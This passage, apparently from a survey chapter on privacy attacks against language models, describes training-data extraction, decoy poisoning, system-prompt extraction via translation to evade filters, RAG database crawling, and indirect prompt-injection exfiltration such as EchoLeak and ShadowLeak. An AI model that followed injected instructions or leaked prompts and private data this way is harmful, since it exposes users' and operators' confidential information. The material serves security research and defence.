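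The standard test takes 100 tokens from a known training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces exactly the next 50. Matching that many by chance is extremely unlikely. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 0.3, it would produce all 50 with probability 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. To check this empirically, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared news articles with training datasets compiled before the articles appeared. Leaving aside direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to 50 to be safe.

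Nasr and colleagues call text that a model completes in this test "discoverably" memorised. By this measure, many models have memorised roughly 1% of their training data. But the test requires a copy of the training data, which an attacker normally lacks, so the researchers call memorised text "extractable" if someone can obtain it without that copy.

Al Sahili and colleagues tested how model size affects extraction, using 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, generated twenty continuations and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This continuation matched the original text for 19.8% of passages with a model of 125 million parameters, 50.8% with 1.3 billion and 70.6% with six billion. The passages come from a benchmark of text chosen to be fairly easy to extract, so these percentages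 are far higher than they would be for training text in general.

To measure the effect of repetition, they trained two small models further on emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. They repeated some emails containing phone numbers up to five times, then gave each model the text before a phone number. The table shows the share of phone numbers each model completed correctly, grouped by how many times the email appeared in the training data.

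| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The Enron emails have been public for years, so both models may have been trained on some of the numbers before this experiment, which could partly explain the high rates for a single copy. The rise from one copy to five is better evidence.

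### Untargeted extraction

Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They wanted any memorised text at all, and said that they were not trying to recover particular pieces. Their method had three steps:

1. **Generate.** They produced 200,000 samples of 256 tokens in each of three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness in the first twenty tokens, and from snippets of five to ten tokens taken from the web.
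2. **Rank.** They sorted each set by six different signs of memorisation.
3. **Check.** For each of the eighteen combinations, they picked 100 samples from the top 1,000. They searched the web for the text, and OpenAI then compared it with the training data.

Of the 1,800 samples, 604 contained memorised text, or 33.5%. The best combination reached 67%.

The ranking method strongly affected how many memorised samples were found. Low perplexity is the obvious sign of memorisation, since a model should assign high probability to text it has stored. But models also assign high probability to repetitive text, such as "I love you" over and over, and to trivial sequences, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Among samples generated from an empty prompt, only 9 of the 100 chosen by perplexity were memorised. Comparing perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text raised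 this to 59, because repetitive text compresses well and therefore ranks lower.

Most of the recovered text was harmless, including news headlines, error logs and licences. But 46 samples named people outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals.

Checking by hand limited how much text the researchers could confirm. Nasr and colleagues automated the check with a searchable index of the training data. They then ran much the same attack on nine models with public training data, prompting them with five-token snippets from Wikipedia. They recovered between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings from a billion tokens of output per model, so earlier attacks had evidently extracted far more than anyone could verify.

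Even so, sampling missed most of the memorised sequences that the standard test found in GPT-Neo 6B. The test identified 5,010, and sampling recovered 1,799 of them, even though the researchers generated several hundred billion tokens. Sampling also recovered 618 that the test had missed, so neither method gives a complete count.

Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word indefinitely. It eventually stopped and produced other text, most of which was nonsense, but some of which was training data. For $200 they obtained more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of web text. The longest ran to over 4,000 characters, and the output included personal information about dozens of people. An earlier test, which prompted the GPT-3.5 version with random snippets, had made ChatGPT seem much safer. Only 0.02%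 of its output tokens belonged to long copies of web text, compared with 0.85% for a related model that was not a chatbot.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack was specific to that model, but it showed that training a model to behave as a chat assistant can hide memorised text without removing it.

Any single attack also extracts only some of the text a model has memorised. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that slightly changing the prompt, or using a smaller version of the model or an earlier checkpoint from its training, extracted different text. Combining the results yielded up to twice as much text, even when the developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

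### Leaks from confused models

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) examined the model's uncertainty about each next token to try to explain why repeating a word led it to output training data. They measured this uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's probability and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 2 bits if four tokens each have probability 1/4.

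Ko and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B 500 word-repetition prompts. The model stopped repeating in 78% of cases, usually producing meaningless text instead. When memorised text appeared, it came just after a run of unusually high entropy. The researchers regard this high-entropy state as necessary but not sufficient for such leaks. The observation may rest on few cases, because in their main comparison word-repetition prompts yielded an exact 50-token match from this model only once in 500 attempts.

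They then tested the idea directly by using GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier, to search for short token strings that kept the model as uncertain as possible throughout. The table gives the share of 500 prompts that led to an exact copy of at least 50 tokens.

| Prompt | LLaMA 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Wikipedia snippet | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
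| Random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| String optimised for uncertainty | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

Random tokens alone make the model output some training text, and optimising for uncertainty at least doubles the rate. The BEAST experiment on wrong answers lacked a random-token control like this one.

The evidence for chatbots is weaker. Ko and colleagues first weakened these models' safety training by training them further on questions paired with wrong answers. After that, the optimised strings produced exact copies for 6.0% of prompts on Llama 3 70B and 2.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama 2's chat version, optimised strings and random tokens each produced copies for 1.2% of prompts before the extra training. Afterwards, the rates were 3.0% for optimised strings and 2.4% for random tokens, a difference of three prompts in 500, so the extra training seems to account for most of the increase.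 The search also needs the model's weights, so an outsider couldn't run it on a closed system.

Still, the results suggest that confusing a model and extracting data from it are not separate kinds of attack. BEAST's untargeted version looks for suffixes that make the reply improbable, and Sadasivan and colleagues counted the wrong answers that followed. Ko and colleagues also made models uncertain, but they measured uncertainty over the prompt and counted copies of training text. An attacker who confuses a model may get a falsehood, nonsense or somebody's real data. A study that counted all three in the same replies could show how often each occurs.

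Confusing the model is a poor way to extract a particular record because the attacker can't control which memorised text comes out. Targeted extraction instead gives the model enough of the memorised text that it assigns a high probability to the rest.

### Completing a known passage

In a targeted attack, the attacker has the opening of a document and wants the rest. They generate several continuations and pick the one that seems most likely to be genuine. This choice is a form of membership inference, since the attacker is judging which candidate was in the training data.

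Al Sahili and colleagues found that specialised membership tests are hardly better than the model's own probability at picking the correct continuation. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, choosing the most probable of twenty continuations was right for 50.8% of passages. The best alternative was right for 51.0%, and several did worse than the model's probability. This isn't very surprising, because the tests mostly use the same token probabilities.

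Generating more continuations can help when the true one is improbable. If a model produces a passage with probability P per sample, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent samples is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. For P = 0.001, this is about 63% with 1,000 samples and about 95% with 3,000. A test that always takes the most probable token can miss such a passage, because it fails if the model ranks a wrong token highest at even one point. For a 50-token passage, P = 0.001 corresponds to an average probability of about 87% per token, so the model has learned even this improbable passage very well.

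Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied text from the start of a book, usually a sentence or two, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request, but the researchers first had to get past safeguards with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

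They counted only passages of at least 100 matching words, allowing small gaps. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
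| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from one run and the researchers chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more.

The book is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by another model, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though, reproduced more than 94% of three other books, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% came to about 3,200 words.

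The harm in this case is to copyright holders, since a published novel isn't confidential. The experiment still matters for privacy because it shows that a commercial chatbot can store a very long text almost word for word and that its safeguards may not stop someone from extracting it. A private letter that appeared only once in the training data would probably be much harder to recover than a famous novel, which appears many times on the web.

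### Records from a company's own data

Private records are more likely to be in the data that companies use to adapt a model to their business. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a chatbot for bookings and travel enquiries, built by training Llama 2 7B on 8,438 dialogues. After each user message, the model writes a structured record of what the user wants, such as a restaurant's name, a time and the number of people. The model is trained to produce these records but not the users' messages, so an attacker targets the records.

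For untargeted extraction, Zhang and colleagues prompted the model with only the marker that begins a record and generated 10,000 samples. With plain sampling, about 14% of the distinct records matched the training data. Ranking them by perplexity and keeping the top 100 raised this to 26%, and their own ranking method raised it to 42%. Individual details, such as a name or a time, were right more often, up to 76% of the time.

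For targeted extraction, the attacker supplied part of a real record and had the model complete it. In the best case, over 70% of the top 100 records and all the individual details matched the training data. Knowing part of a record therefore made the attack much more precise.

But these measures are lenient, because a detail counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the training data, and an extracted record counts if it is part of any real record. "Train, Friday, two people" therefore counts as a successful extraction, although it is easy to guess and identifies nobody. The attacker also needs to see the model's token probabilities, which some services hide, and to have a genuine piece of the record to start from. The researchers took those pieces from the training data.

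In an apparent exception to the rule that longer prompts help, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of correct completions fell as they supplied more of a record, and recovered only once the prompt contained more than six details. They attribute the fall partly to repetition in the training data, which include a new record after every message. Details from early in a conversation appear again in all the later records, while those from the end may appear only once, and a long prompt leaves the model to complete these rarer details. A conversation can also continue in several reasonable ways, so a model may produce a different continuation even if it has memorised the right one.

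### Planting decoys in the training data

The attacks described so far exploit whatever a model happened to memorise. An attacker who can add to the training data may be able to make the model memorise someone else's secret. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) did this with decoys in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*. Suppose a company's data contain the words "SSN number for Alice is", followed by her US Social Security number. The attacker, who knows the form of the sentence but not the number, adds about a hundred copies, each with a random number in place of the real one.

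In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker also controls part of the training process and makes the model treat the decoys as text to avoid. Training then lowers the probability of the decoys, while the company's own data raises the probability of Alice's number. Both can happen only if the model stores her number as an exception. On GPT-2 Small, this attack raised the probability of one such number from 0.07 to 0.92.

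In the more realistic version, the attacker can only contribute data. They prefix each decoy with a short string of tokens, calculated on a similar model so that ordinary training on the decoys has nearly the same effect. Al Mamun and colleagues tested 100 secrets on nine language models. They counted the secrets with a probability above 0.10, which is enough to give an attacker a 65% chance of seeing the secret in ten samples. The share was at most 15% on any model without an attack, and between 92% and 100% with the data-only attack.

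The conditions favoured the attacker, because the models were small or lightly adapted and were trained for twenty passes over the data. The attack also depended on the number of decoys. In a test on one secret, fifty decoys had little effect, while 500 or more weakened the attack. The experiment still shows that integrity and confidentiality can be closely connected, because the attacker corrupts the training to expose data.

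Al Mamun and colleagues then repeated the attack under differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one record by capping its effect on the weights and adding random noise. The parameter ε measures the strength of the privacy guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. The model did not produce the secret at any noise level when asked for it.

The researchers next tried an indirect method. They measured the probability the model assigned to each candidate number, then changed a few digits and measured again. The true number should stand out because all its neighbours get much lower probabilities. It ranked first only in two runs with so little noise that ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it was only in the top 100, and its score was below the decoys' average, so it didn't stand out. The model in that run was also much worse at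 predicting text. These results, all from one secret and one small model, support much less than the researchers' conclusion that the method defeats differential privacy as people commonly use it.

### Telling real secrets from invented ones

An attacker who extracts a memorised passage may still be unable to identify it. In the sampling example, 1,000 samples contain the true passage once on average, and the other 999 may look just as convincing.

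Researchers try to extract text they can check, so much of the evidence concerns public documents. They also try to estimate how often a match could be accidental. Ahmed and colleagues included a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models could continue its opening. Their word-matching rule also screened out imitations. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the right characters and similar events, but no passage was close enough to the original to count.

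The measured success rate of extraction depends partly on how close a copy has to be. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines extraction as producing text whose similarity to a training example exceeds some threshold. In Ko and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3 70B, the success rate was 6.0% for exact copies but 18.8% if up to ten of the 50 tokens could differ. That tolerance is reasonable for prose but not for a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong.

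An attacker with no reference copy has to rely mainly on the model's confidence to tell genuine continuations from false ones. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this approach on the most probable continuation for each of 1,000 passages. About half of these continuations were wrong. In a randomly chosen pair of one genuine and one false continuation, the model's probability was higher for the genuine one about 83% of the time. A score that compares the continuation's probability after the known opening with its probability alone ranked the genuine one higher 88% of the time.

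Results from Zhang and colleagues show why the comparison with the opening matters. They found that perplexity over a whole record, including the part they had supplied, identified genuine records less well than random choice. The supplied part came from the training data, so it had low perplexity even when the rest was wrong. A score much like the one that worked best for Al Sahili and colleagues gave better results.

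An attacker can trust the accepted guesses less when fewer of the original guesses were right. Using Al Sahili and colleagues' best score, an attacker can accept 41% of the genuine continuations along with 5% of the false ones. From 508 genuine and 492 false continuations, the attacker would accept about 208 genuine and 25 false, so 89% of those accepted would be genuine. If only 50 of the 1,000 were genuine, which may be closer to a real attack on text that is harder to extract, the same rates would yield about 20 genuine continuations and 48 false ones, so only 30% would be genuine.

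An attacker can easily test some secrets by calling a phone number or trying a password, so even a list of mostly wrong guesses is valuable. A claim about someone's health is much harder to check. If the model made it up, nothing has leaked, but the person can still suffer if others believe it.

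## Extracting system prompts, documents and user data

A model can reproduce text from its context much more reliably than text from its training data. It can copy a system prompt, a retrieved document or an email directly from its input, but it can reproduce a training passage only if that passage is stored in its weights. Language models copy well because quoting, translating and summarising all depend on copying.

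These leaks are also easier to fix. Once an operator deletes a file from a database, the model can no longer copy it from there, whereas removing memorised text usually requires retraining the model.

These attacks also work because instructions and data share one channel, so a model may obey a request to repeat text that belongs to someone else. An attacker needs a way to get text into the context, private data that the model can read, and a way to get that data out. An attacker who uses the system directly can type a message and read the reply, so they need only a model that can read private data. To steal another user's data, the attacker has to find other ways to insert text and get the data out.

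### System prompts

The simplest attack on a system prompt is to ask the model to repeat the conversation so far. The system prompt is part of that conversation, so a model that complies copies it into the reply.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often such requests extract a hidden prompt. They wrote five requests, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into a hundred more, and sent each one in a fresh conversation. They tested eleven models on 853 hidden prompts, including role descriptions from a public list and opening messages people had sent to ChatGPT. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

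They used two measures of success. The strict one required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. The looser one required at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the guess in the right order, though not necessarily next to each other.

By the looser measure, the average success rate ranged from 67.9% on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95.2% on the largest Llama 2 chat model, with GPT-4 at 86.0%. By the strict measure, it ranged from 42.5% to 74.1%, with GPT-4 at 63.3%. GPT-4 and Llama 2 mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but this didn't prevent the leaks. The researchers hadn't told any of these models to keep the prompt secret, but Geiping and colleagues gave that instruction in the experiment described earlier, and their optimised string still recovered most of the text.

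An attacker also has to judge whether an extracted prompt is genuine, since a model can invent a plausible one. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito did this by comparing the responses to differently worded requests. Invented prompts tend to vary, so if many requests produce the same text, the model is probably copying it from its real prompt. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions with known true prompts. Given one extraction and the others from the same service, this model estimates how much of the true prompt the extraction contains, and the attacker keeps the extraction with the highest estimate.

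When the estimate was above 90%, the guess was right more than 90% of the time for every model in the main comparison except Alpaca-7B, for which it was right 80% of the time. The estimate helps less than these figures suggest with models that leak most of their prompts. Without it, an attacker who trusted every guess about GPT-4 would have been right 86% of the time by the looser measure. As with memorised text, the test would probably be less accurate against a model that rarely leaks.

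Comparing extractions also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In 2024, the researchers extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's system prompt in several languages and got consistent results. The extracted text lacked three sentences from a version that Amanda Askell of Anthropic had posted, and it had one extra sentence. The researchers think Anthropic had probably updated the prompt. That is plausible, but a model that always skipped the same sentences would also give consistent results.

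Researchers asked models to translate their system prompts to get around filters that look for the prompt's own words. Bing Chat had instructions not to discuss its rules, and the request failed in English, but in Japanese it produced what appears to be its system prompt. In a controlled test, the researchers built a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. The original attack then failed completely on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a version of Vicuna. But when they asked for the prompt in a reversibly altered form, they recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from the largest Llama 2 model, about 35% from a mid-sized Vicuna and almost none from Alpaca-7B.

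The success rates are out of date, since all of these models are from 2024 or earlier. The filter result may still apply, because a model that follows instructions better can also disguise its output better, but three models from different developers are little evidence of a trend. Across all eleven models, the correlation between general ability and leaking without a filter was only 0.28, too weak to mean much in a sample this small.

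### Whether a system prompt is a secret

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito conclude that "prompts are not secrets", meaning that operators can't keep them hidden. Many companies still want to. The researchers note that a company may build its product on a model that anyone can use, so the prompt is the main thing that makes the product distinctive. Someone who obtains the prompt can largely reproduce the product, and people buy and sell prompts in marketplaces. The researchers also showed that an attacker can often identify the model behind a service by running the extracted prompt on several candidate models and comparing the replies. With six candidates, this method identified the right model 71.7% of the time.

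Extracting a prompt that its developer has published, as in the Claude example, reveals nothing confidential, even though the NIST taxonomy classifies prompt extraction as a privacy compromise.

The severity of a leak depends on what the prompt contains. If it contains a password or a customer's details, anyone who can talk to the chatbot may be able to extract them, and the operator is at fault for putting them there. If it contains only rules about tone and scope, the loss is mostly commercial, though the rules may also help an attacker plan a jailbreak. It therefore makes sense for an operator to treat a commercially valuable prompt as confidential, but to write any prompt assuming that users will eventually read it.

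### Documents in a RAG database

In a RAG system, the attacker must also get the software to fetch the right documents. An embedding model turns each document and the user's query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The software then finds the k documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's and adds them to the language model's context.

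Attackers usually write a query in two parts. One part resembles the documents they want, so that the software retrieves them from its database, and the other asks the model to repeat them. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on extracting data from agents' memories, describes most existing attacks on these databases this way.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, used such queries for both targeted and untargeted extraction, changing only the first part. They attacked a database of 500,000 Enron emails and another of 200,000 patient-doctor conversations, with k set to 2. For untargeted extraction, the first part was random text from the web. For targeted extraction, it was either a phrase that often comes before a personal detail, such as a phone number, or a question about a named disease. The table shows how many of the 250 queries in each attack made the model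 copy at least 20 tokens from the database, and how many targeted items it revealed.

| Database | Model | Untargeted queries with a copy | Targeted queries with a copy | Targeted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama 2 7B | 107 | 118 | 89 |
| Medical | Llama 2 13B | 96 | 54 | 41 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5 | 115 | 183 | 148 |
| Email | Llama 2 7B | 54 | 46 | 107 |
| Email | Llama 2 13B | 95 | 117 | 256 |
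| Email | GPT-3.5 | 116 | 129 | 205 |

The targeted items are whole conversations in the medical database and single personal details in the emails, so one query to the emails can yield several items. Targeted queries produced more copies than untargeted ones in four of the six comparisons. To extract memorised text, a targeted attacker usually needs the words that come before the secret. Here, a rough description of the subject is enough because the retrieval software searches for matching text. However, the researchers chose only the kind of information in advance and didn't test whether an attacker could get a particular patient's record.

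The two parts of a query can interfere because the software computes one embedding for the whole query. Zeng and colleagues found that their longest request to repeat the context reduced the number of different documents retrieved, probably because it made the queries more alike. Retrieving more documents per query helped little, because the model often copied only part of one document.

They also found that adding retrieved documents made models much less likely to output memorised training data, although the retrieved documents themselves can leak.

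The untargeted attack reached very little of the email database. The 250 queries retrieved 452 different emails, less than 0.1% of the total. More recent attacks use what they have already extracted to choose the next query. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, published such an attack in November 2026. It repeats four steps:

1. Send a query that ends with a request to copy the retrieved passages.
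2. Save the passages that are not near-duplicates of earlier ones.
3. Replace tokens in a new passage until its embedding is sufficiently different from those already used.
4. Send the altered passage as the next query.

The attacker doesn't know which embedding model the target uses, so the program measures difference with one on the attacker's own computer. For an altered passage T and a set E of earlier embeddings, it maximises

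novelty(T) = −(1/|E|) × Σ cos(embedding of T, e),

where the sum runs over every e in E. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A slightly altered passage retrieves documents close to the known one, while a heavily altered one may reach another part of the database. The program doesn't know in advance which will work better, so it makes up to six versions of each passage, with different amounts of change.

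The researchers tested the attack on five databases of 1,000 documents each. They then repeated the test with Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, checking both the queries and the replies.

| Database | Target model | Queries | Recovered | Recovered with classifier | Queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 2,000 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Mini-Wikipedia | Phi-3.5-mini | 2,000 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
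| Neural Bridge RAG | Llama 3.2 3B | 2,000 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| TREC-COVID | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| SciDocs | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.2% |

The classifier blocked 40.8% of queries on one database and 1.2% on another, even though every query ended with the same request to copy the documents. It was probably reacting more to the subject matter or the scrambled wording than to the extraction attempt.

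The measure of recovery is lenient. A document counts as recovered if its overlap with the extracted text scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a substantial part may be missing or wrong. The databases are also small. Even at the best rate, about one new document per query, recovering half a million emails would take roughly half a million queries, which an operator could easily notice. This may help explain why *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, May 2026) described existing attacks as typically having low extraction rates, although it was also introducing its own attack.

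The small size of the target models is less of a reason to discount the results. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced retrieved text more fully than Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which the researchers attribute to the GPT models being better at following instructions. Of the four styles of wording they tried, detailed step-by-step instructions worked best, and telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked worst because it often triggered a refusal.

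Qi and colleagues treat extraction from a database as untargeted when the attacker wants every document. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this "aggregate" extraction.

An attacker doesn't always need exact copies. RAGCrawler, another attack that Coşğun and colleagues tested, asks ordinary questions and collects the information in the answers. It recovered at most 1% of any database by their measure of copying. But on the Wikipedia database, its questions that got useful answers led the system to retrieve 63.9% of the documents, compared with 51.5% for SNAPRAG. Counting copies can therefore miss a leak, although these figures don't show how much of each document the answers revealed.

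These attacks breach confidentiality only if the database holds something the user isn't entitled to see. If a company's chatbot answers questions from its public manuals, extracting the manuals is at most a nuisance. The danger arises when an operator gives the model private files and relies on it to reveal only the parts the user is allowed to see.

### User data sent out by agents

An attacker who wants someone else's emails usually can't question that person's assistant directly. Instead, the attacker uses an indirect prompt injection to get the data out through a channel they can observe.

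EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the official identifier CVE-2025-32711, worked this way. Copilot is an assistant that can read its user's emails and work files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it in May and disclosed it in June. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

- **What went in:** The attacker sent the victim an email with instructions for Copilot. The instructions read like an ordinary request to a colleague, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions didn't catch them.
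- **What happened:** When the victim later asked Copilot a question about work, the software retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot followed the instructions and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer.
- **What came out:** The victim's software tried to load the image automatically, which sent the address, and the details in it, to the attacker. The request went through a Microsoft service that the software was allowed to contact.

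Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so EchoLeak sent the data out when Copilot's answer was displayed. Security researchers call it a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to open a link, though they did have to use Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that leaked data only if the user clicked on a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production system, but its only known use was a demonstration by researchers.

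ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer might have no record of it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Radware's researchers saw no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

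On September 8, 2026, Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, published a flaw that involved a less obvious channel. ChatGPT can run code in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. In January, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment* (Willison, 2026) had reported that code there couldn't make ordinary internet connections but could download software packages through an internal service. Containers from different accounts shared this service. Check Point found that each container could attach notes to a package and read notes that others had left, so two accounts could exchange data without either container connecting to the internet.

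eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) describes three ways in. A victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a customised version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its settings. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it but also collected the attacker's command from the shared service, carried it out with the victim's permissions and left the result there. In the demonstration, it read email data from a connected Gmail account and passed them to the attacker's session. The only sign the victim could see was a label next to the reply, which appeared after ChatGPT had already read the mail, as medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reported.

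Because this channel let an attacker send a command and read the result, the attacker could begin with an untargeted search and then ask for a particular message. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to specify in the email what to look for.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal service out of use. Security Arsenal, a security company, listed no confirmed abuse in its write-up of the flaw, and neither eSecurity Planet nor TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* mentions any victims. This is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed. Security Arsenal points out that the attack runs no program on the victim's computer and that its traffic goes to OpenAI's own addresses, so most companies' monitoring would miss it. OpenAI is better placed than its customers to look for past abuse.

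According to medianet, Check Point also says the same internal service was behind the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That connection makes the shared service a more serious weakness, but it isn't evidence that anyone stole users' email.

### Why breaking one link is enough

Each of these attacks on users required the assistant to read the attacker's text, have access to private data and have a way to send data out, so removing any one of these conditions would have stopped the leak. Without the attacker's text, the assistant has no instruction to send the data. If it can't read anything private, an attacker can hijack it but can't steal private data. If it can't send data out, it may still collect the data as instructed, but the data stays in the victim's own session.

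In the earlier Copilot flaw, data left only after the user clicked, so a cautious user could still stop the leak. System prompts and RAG databases leak through the reply itself, so the operator can't remove the outgoing channel. The operator can instead keep secrets out of the prompt and limit each user's searches to documents that the user may see.

It is hard to keep an attacker's text out of an assistant that reads email or the web. EchoLeak's email passed a filter designed to catch such messages, and OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", as eSecurity Planet reports. Measured success rates for injection vary widely. In the 2026 test on agents described earlier, optimised suffixes often worked on the small open model they were built for, but rarely on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The low rate on Gemini is only partly reassuring, because those suffixes came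 from an automated search on another model, while EchoLeak used ordinary prose adapted to its target.

Removing an assistant's access to private data stops attackers from using it to extract that data, but the assistant often needs the data to do its job. For example, it has to read its user's email to summarise it. The user can still disconnect accounts that a task doesn't need, which limits what any one attack can reach.

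Closing the outgoing channel keeps the assistant more useful, but the operator has to find every channel. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from ChatGPT's containers, yet the package service still carried data between accounts. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes another route, from the same kind of container to the public internet. OpenAI closed it on February 20, 2026, and Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* reports no sign that attackers had used it. The Hacker News's *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that even Lockdown Mode, a restrictive ChatGPT setting, had a flaw that let chats leak until OpenAI patched it.

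Closing every outgoing channel would protect only confidentiality, because the attacker's text would remain in the context and could still make the assistant give its user a false answer.

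## Causing wrong answers by changing the question

A person who can change only the question can still make a model answer wrongly. Researchers have done this with nonsense tokens, rewordings that keep the meaning, irrelevant remarks and invented details. Most of their experiments test a model's reliability rather than imitate a likely attack.

### Why a model guesses

A model that lacks the information to answer often guesses instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such guesses to both pretraining and post-training.

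In the first stage, a model learns which texts are probable. Kalai and colleagues relate producing true statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Suppose that half the statements in a test are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model can act as the judge if a statement passes whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. With V as the set of valid statements, they prove that

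error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the passing statements and their total probability in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that this gap is small after the first stage.

Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If nothing in the data indicates a person's birthday, the model misjudges about half the statements, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its probabilities would be far from those in the data, so δ would be large.

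The proof assumes error-free training data, and the errors in real data would make the model wrong more often. The proof also shows that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Statisticians use that share to estimate how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

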